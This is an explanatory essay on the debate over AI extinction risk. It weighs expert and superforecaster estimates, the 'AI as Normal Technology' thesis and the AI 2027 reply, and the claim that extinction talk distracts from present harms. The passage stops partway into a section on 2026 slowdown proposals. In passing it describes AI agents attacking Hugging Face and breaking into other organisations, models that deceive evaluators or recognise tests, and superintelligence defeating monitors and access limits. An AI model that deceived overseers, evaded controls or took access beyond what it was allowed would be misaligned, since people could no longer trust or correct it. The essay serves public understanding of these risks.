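The people who agree to answer may also differ from those who don't. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The invitations revealed little about the subject, to avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, but nobody knows what the other 85% think. In the tournament, around four in ten experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. People who already believe that a danger is serious are more likely to become experts on it. This is true of volcanologists too, but they can check their beliefs against past eruptions, and AI experts have no comparable record.

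Wording can change the answer even when the subject stays the same. Failure to control AI is only one of the ways advances in AI might lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for it in 2023 was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made it easier to believe. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since people tend to answer 5% or 10% rather than 7%, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

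The same survey contained a larger anomaly in its forecasts of automation. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If wording can move researchers' forecasts about their own field by 69 years, no one should rely on the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction.

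Ezra Karger, who led the 2022 tournament, has described an even larger effect among members of the public. Their typical estimate of the chance of extinction fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when the questioner first gave examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. People who rarely think about small probabilities seem to use "a few per cent" to mean "unlikely". Specialists should be less prone to this, but Hinton uses numbers in a fairly similar way. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he told the Guardian in October that he only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not to make a prediction. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

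That is a sensible way to explain why a risk deserves attention, but it uses the number for emphasis. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, had complained in September that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a similar objection from outside the big companies. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

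Gold is right that the probabilities are falsely precise. But a researcher who refuses to give a number must use words such as "possible" or "serious", which one listener may take to mean one in a million and another to mean one in three. A range with reasons would be more useful than a bare figure or no figure. Carlsmith's report gave a range and explained it, unlike most of the statements of September 2026.

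### Whose track record counts

Nobody can check a probability of extinction the way they can check a 10% chance of rain, by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast. Even a decade of survival would teach people very little. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 1%. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the sceptic's estimate should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because survival was very likely on either view (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52). The best available substitute for a direct check is to look at how well the same kinds of people have forecast questions whose answers are now known.

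In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September.

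On the recent questions that Todd scored, the outsiders did worse than the insiders. This counts against the view of the science writer Philip Ball (2026), who contends in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Some insiders' predictions have been badly wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, but hospitals went on needing radiologists.

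Being right about AI's short-term progress does not mean the insiders are right about extinction. The nearest thing to a test of this comes from the 2022 tournament, whose participants forecast whether an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and AI did it in July 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had been settled by mid-2025, the experts' overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', and there was no clear link between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of existential risk.

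The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises suggest why. They already thought in 2023 that people would probably build dangerous systems, so treating the first two premises as certain multiplies their total risk by only about 1.4. Their estimate was low because they expected people to contain the damage, and no benchmark score or revenue figure tests that. Their mistakes about speed still matter, because if they expected people to have decades to learn to control such systems, and the systems arrive in a few years, they should be less confident about containment.

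The insiders have earned some trust on how fast the technology will improve, where they have inside knowledge and quick feedback. They also have relevant knowledge about whether a system will acquire dangerous goals, but almost no feedback. Whether governments, companies and armies could stop such a system depends on politics and security as much as on neural networks, and an AI researcher may know less about that than a general or a civil servant.

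Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, applies a similar distinction to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. But he defends Coxon against people who exaggerated how junior Coxon was, and thinks Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He complains that journalists rarely separate Coxon's account of those beliefs from the parts of his warning that are speculation or outside his expertise.

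### Whether insiders exaggerate

Some critics think the warnings reflect the industry's interests more than the technology's risks. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that when insiders call their product a threat to humanity, they are also claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, while the harm AI already does gets less attention. The timing makes this somewhat plausible, since Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. But that doesn't show that anyone issued the warnings to attract investors.

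It is hard to explain the warnings as a sales pitch, because a company advertising its power would hardly have its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan for controlling its main product. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. His word is the only evidence for this, but if he is right, the companies were playing down the danger.

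Some of those who gave warnings also gave up jobs or risked losing money. Coxon left both Anthropic and the industry. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back anyone's shares. Self-interest can also be a reason to dismiss warnings. Huang, for example, sells the chips and would lose a great deal if governments restricted training.

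These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but people can sincerely believe something false, and Ball's version of the charge allows for this. He thinks the industry, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, has promoted a myth of brilliant men making things that nobody else can understand, so successfully that its members now believe it themselves. He cites the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In their view, the real dispute is over journalists treating the builders of AI as the natural authorities on its dangers, not over whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

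A shared story could spread without anybody lying. Many people joined Anthropic because they were already worried about AI, and they work beside others who joined for the same reason. In 2019, Hubinger was writing about systems that fake good behaviour, long before he could have observed one. Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. But the argument from framing can't settle the matter, because where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Critics also have communities and favourite stories, so somebody still has to examine the reasons for each view.

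A few people with little stake in the industry have started to do so. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He invited another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be, not because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern. He had long worried more about climate change, and came to think that his objections to AI risk were beginner's objections that others had already answered in print, though he does not claim that those answers are correct. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and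 found it better than he had expected, but remained very uncertain. His uncertainty is modest evidence that the argument is neither obviously silly nor obviously sound.

### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the source of these disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The study used several language models to break each speaker's argument into premises and sort them into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. The interviews yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs.

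The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, thinks the risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence for ever. They agree about what AI can do today and that extinction is unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects every attack to meet a countermeasure, so that a personal AI assistant would block a manipulative system much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

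Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The language models also had to infer at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Still, the pattern fits the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, which was mostly about containment.

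Disagreements about cause and effect have been slow to resolve, though they ought to be easier than disagreements about values because evidence can bear on them. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The organisers also looked for questions about the years before 2030 whose answers would narrow the gap, but found none that either side expected to narrow it much.

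## "AI as normal technology": the case that the danger is overstated

Superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk mainly because they expected people to contain dangerous AI systems. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave detailed reasons for expecting this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough.

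Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be as important as electricity under their thesis. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that acts for itself and outgrows human control. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their thesis doesn't depend on any model being weak, so they were puzzled when interest in it surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people.

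### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies use it to build applications, such as an AI code editor. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the applications, and the economy changes only as they reorganise their work, which factory owners also had to do for electricity.

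Most benchmarks measure only the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a court filing takes judgement and has no answer sheet to mark it against. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional work.

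Turning a method into an application can be quick when mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied data to improve the software further. That process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

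Hospitals have good reason to be just as careful. The software company Epic sold them a tool to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as setting insurance premiums or judging criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

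Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

Slow diffusion supports the claim that the danger is far off, but only for dangers that depend on widespread use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. AI companies that use AI in their own research don't have to wait either. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of cyberattacks or recursive self-improvement.

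### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. As they describe it, the fear is that greater capability will give AI systems more power, which will lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent more capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power AI systems gain.

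Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human bodies and brains have hardly changed since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

In chess, a player with a computer can hardly do better than copy its moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess. When parts of a task need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate those parts and leave people in control of the whole.

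"AI as Normal Technology" also makes a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that people are already close to the best possible performance at such tasks, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Of the two, persuasion matters more for safety, since a system that could talk its guards into anything would be very hard to confine.

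Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods of control largely from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitors check for unusual behaviour. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", each program gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI, much as factory workers now supervise machines.

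If these methods keep working as AI improves, an AI takeover is unlikely, not just distant.

### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Companies usually have a commercial reason to prevent accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to cover the cases where they don't. Competition could weaken that incentive, but their main example, the self-driving car industry, suggests that it doesn't have to. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, notorious for neglecting safety, had to sell its self-driving business.

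In social media, by contrast, competition pushed companies towards feeds that relied more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Regulators were slow to act, partly because a social harm is harder to trace to an algorithm than a crash is to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the cars are a favourable example. They leave out military AI, where governments may be especially reluctant to slow down.

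Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests can ever work well against misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the steps that make it fraud happen outside the request. Refusals strict enough to stop careful criminals would also block honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put the main defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for the materials.

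Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks. In the standard thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They answer that nobody would give such a system that much responsibility without first trying it on smaller jobs. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

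This answer works against a system that takes instructions too literally, but not against one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add defences outside the model. They may be right, but this is the weakest part of the essay. Some models can already recognise when they are being tested, and a deceptive model that did so would pass just as a safe one would.

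Narayanan and Kapoor explain what they mean by "speculative" with the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. In the same way, research might show that the true risk from misaligned AI is zero. They contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which further observation is unlikely to settle. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, and not to base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. If AI is a normal technology, they think harms such as inequality, job losses in particular occupations and mass surveillance matter far more than the risk from misaligned AI.

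### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Governments might do this with export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Nonproliferation would also leave society dependent on a few companies. If thousands of products used the same model, a flaw in it could affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows. And if someone stole the model, there might be few other defenses to limit the damage.

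Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of AI and jobs but thought AI's cyber and biological risks justified "extraordinary" government action. They answered that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even though scarce uranium was a bottleneck, and that publicly available AI models were at most a few months behind the best ones.

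They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

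For AI they propose similar measures:

- Pay experts to find and report flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, not only in that of technology companies.
- Use AI to test the defences of organisations that can't afford security teams.
- Screen orders for synthetic biological material and track access to dangerous substances.

Resilience does not develop automatically. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites for a time in the early internet, and that the US government has done little to build resilience against AI. Building it takes many agencies and a lot of money, while restricting a few companies may take a single order from the president. A RAND paper gives governments a more self-interested reason to make the effort. A country's net gain from AI depends on its losses from accidents and misuse, so managing the risks well could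 be a national advantage.

Most of these measures would be useful whichever side is right about superintelligence, but open-weight models are a difficult case. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they spread power and defensive tools more widely, but concede that these models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That readiness helps less here than with other policies, because a government can't recall model weights that people have already copied.

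### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

In the same month as the normal technology essay, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

The reply argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their employers. This doesn't refute the point about the economy, because a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without the hospital being reorganised. The reply's better example is the AI companies, which face few regulations and know how to use their product. In the group's scenario, AI companies,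 governments and armed forces matter most, and the rest of the economy could lag without changing the outcome much.

The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The two decades spent on self-driving cars may therefore reflect how much data current AI needs, which could fall, rather than a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn to drive. The comparison understates how much learning humans need, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, but it still suggests that AI could learn much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually. The group agrees but says that gradual change can still be fast.

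The group also sees no reason why human ability should be the limit. Someone writing about forecasting in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, before researchers identified superforecasters and found ways to combine many people's judgements.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI can be controlled without being aligned. The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing will stop. An intelligence agency therefore cares a great deal about its employees' loyalty, however good its computer security is. The group accepts that monitoring and access limits would work on weaker AI and gain time, but expects superintelligence to defeat them. The joke illustrates why alignment would matter if AI became that capable, but it isn't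 evidence that AI will.

The group's case is stronger on speculative risk. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, so that risk is hardly less speculative than the risk from AI. The group also points to early March 2020, when some people looked at the growth in coronavirus cases and expected a pandemic. Others thought this required too many unproven assumptions, because most alarming things don't happen. Their general rule was sensible, but they were badly wrong. The group admits that it picked a case in which the alarm was justified, and that the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 was unfounded. It argues only that people who are unsure whether something is dangerous shouldn't act as if they knew it was safe.

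### What the two sides agreed on, and how the thesis has moved

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the world. The three signatories who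 co-wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The two sides were even closer on policy. Both said that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. They supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also agreed that very rapid progress inside a company, hidden from the public, could be catastrophic. A government could act on these points without deciding which side is right about superintelligence.

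Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted in the Asterisk statement that AI could eventually automate most mental tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. That would put AI near the top of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, well above electricity. "Normal" therefore describes how the change happens, gradually and with people in charge, and places no firm limit on how large it could be.

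A year later their position had changed again. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL and described AI as "a transformative general-purpose technology". The 2025 essay had already called electricity transformative, so applying the word to AI is less of a concession than it may seem. The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they didn't discuss it much because they expected obstacles outside the laboratory to keep it from leading to superintelligence, though they said their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda.

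Early results from Kapoor and colleagues favour the sceptics. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and how well it does on tasks that are not.

Kapoor and colleagues have also become more critical of people who use bottlenecks as an excuse to keep things as they are. If AI designs drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, many sceptics only point out that trials are slow, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could safely be faster. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI changes society, and they still call resilience the most neglected defence.

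### The thesis at the end of 2026

Some of these expectations have lasted better than others.

| Expectation in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI changes the economy gradually, over decades | Has held so far |
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, without replacing them at work | On course or ahead on benchmarks; most experts still have their jobs |
| AI does not persuade people much better than trained humans do | Under strong pressure |
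| AI probably makes no independent scientific discoveries before early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics; less clear elsewhere |
| The risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it | Contradicted by the attack on Hugging Face |
| Companies shut down and redesign systems that misbehave in small tasks | OpenAI did not do so in time |

The forecast about the economy has done best, though, as with electricity, the first few years are too early for a firm verdict.

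The prediction about persuasion has held up less well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that giving to charity is not acting against one's own interests, an objection they had made to earlier experiments. But if humans were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, AI should not have beaten professional canvassers so easily.

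Covert manipulation looks less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report that a chatbot that quietly argued against users' views for eight weeks shifted those views by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21.

AI has also proved important new results in mathematics, more than two years before the date in the joint statement. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' distinction, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while testing a new drug takes patients and time. But it also shows that a bottleneck in one field may not exist in another.

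The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the thesis. The harm occurred during development, before any customer had adopted the main model. OpenAI had let testing continue after early signs of trouble, whereas in the paperclip robot story someone shuts the robot down at that point.

The incident also supports part of the essay, because the precautions that would probably have prevented it are the ones the essay recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 against building large organisations of AI agents under a developer's control, because these could gain dangerous amounts of power. But their confidence depends on companies taking such precautions, and one of the richest AI companies did not, despite strong commercial reasons to be careful. Resilience was uneven too, since Hugging Face noticed its intruders but two of the organisations that Anthropic's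 models broke into did not.

Another test is harder to score. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents come much closer to that than those of early 2025, but whether they pass depends on how reliable an assistant must be. The joint statement compares AI with a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight to Paris but would not book one to London by accident.

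On this evidence, the danger may still be far off if it depends on AI spreading through the economy, but there is less reason to expect a delay inside the AI companies. It is still unclear whether a takeover is unlikely, because although people took back the access that AI agents had gained in July, those agents were not trying very hard to keep it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

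The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became prominent in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bill Gates was among those who signed it.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied on the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They suspected that most of the signatories thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, and they pointed out that existing systems were already doing harm. They also expected people to do terrible things with AI long before AI did them by itself. Rules against rogue AI, they added, might give more power to the companies whose leaders had signed. They compared those leaders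 to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as firefighters.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained the supposed mechanism in the magazine Noema later in 2023. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. They pointed out that an asteroid could cause our extinction, yet people spend little on deflecting asteroids because other problems seem more pressing. A rule against one danger could also worsen another. For example, banning the open release of models might help prevent a rogue system but make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias.

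Richards and colleagues also thought extinction extremely unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene before that happened. The argument from limited time and money is about attention rather than probability, so it would still have some force if the probability of extinction were 5%.

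*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms into a series of causal claims and questions them. For example, some critics say that such talk created hype and drew in investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. More investment also need not mean less attention to current harms. The paper accepts that people could use talk of extinction as a distraction if they discussed only imaginary future systems and played down present problems.

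The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

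Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. Gilardi concluded, in a University of Zurich press release, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is much weaker evidence against Richards and colleagues' version, because a research council can't spend the same grant twice, even if people can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas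 can leave documented harms overlooked. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from following the news for years, and the concern people report in a survey may not affect how they vote.

Researchers could test the institutional version by comparing regulators' budgets and agendas before and after May 2023 to see whether work on bias, surveillance or labour conditions shrank as work on extinction grew. They would have to decide how to count work that serves both purposes. For example, a rule that made companies isolate and monitor their agents would have protected Hugging Face from a present harm in July 2026, and people who fear a takeover want the same rule.

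## The 2026 proposals to slow AI: weighing its benefits against a chance of extinction

In 2026 many of the people building frontier AI asked governments to help them slow it down. These proposals would slow AI's progress, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society better at withstanding harm from AI. Slowing AI would also delay whatever good it would do. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much the risk would fall in the time gained, and on whose lives count.

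### From an open letter to the outline of a law

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The total soon passed 1,300. The signatories said that the world lacked the tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

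Amodei, who had signed the letter, called for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult without government support.
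- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would make much of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

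The most novel part of the proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend this period. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any person understanding the process. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be unworkable, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

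### What a year is worth

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so using them to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do both, so researchers can now study those dangers. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

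Amodei also says the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei is surely right that carelessness would make things worse, but care may not be enough, since aligning superintelligence may require a discovery that nobody makes in the extra year.

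Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population.

If AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For someone who accepts Hubinger's 10%, a year of safety work would need to remove about a twelfth of the risk, which seems possible. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would reject the delay, because the total risk is below 0.8 points. But if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths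 in its first year, the delay would need to remove only 0.08 points, and even the superforecasters' estimate could justify it.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer each year, about five times the usual American rate, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose the risk figure only for illustration. In his simplest model, people should go on using the AI as long as:

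growth from AI ÷ yearly chance of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

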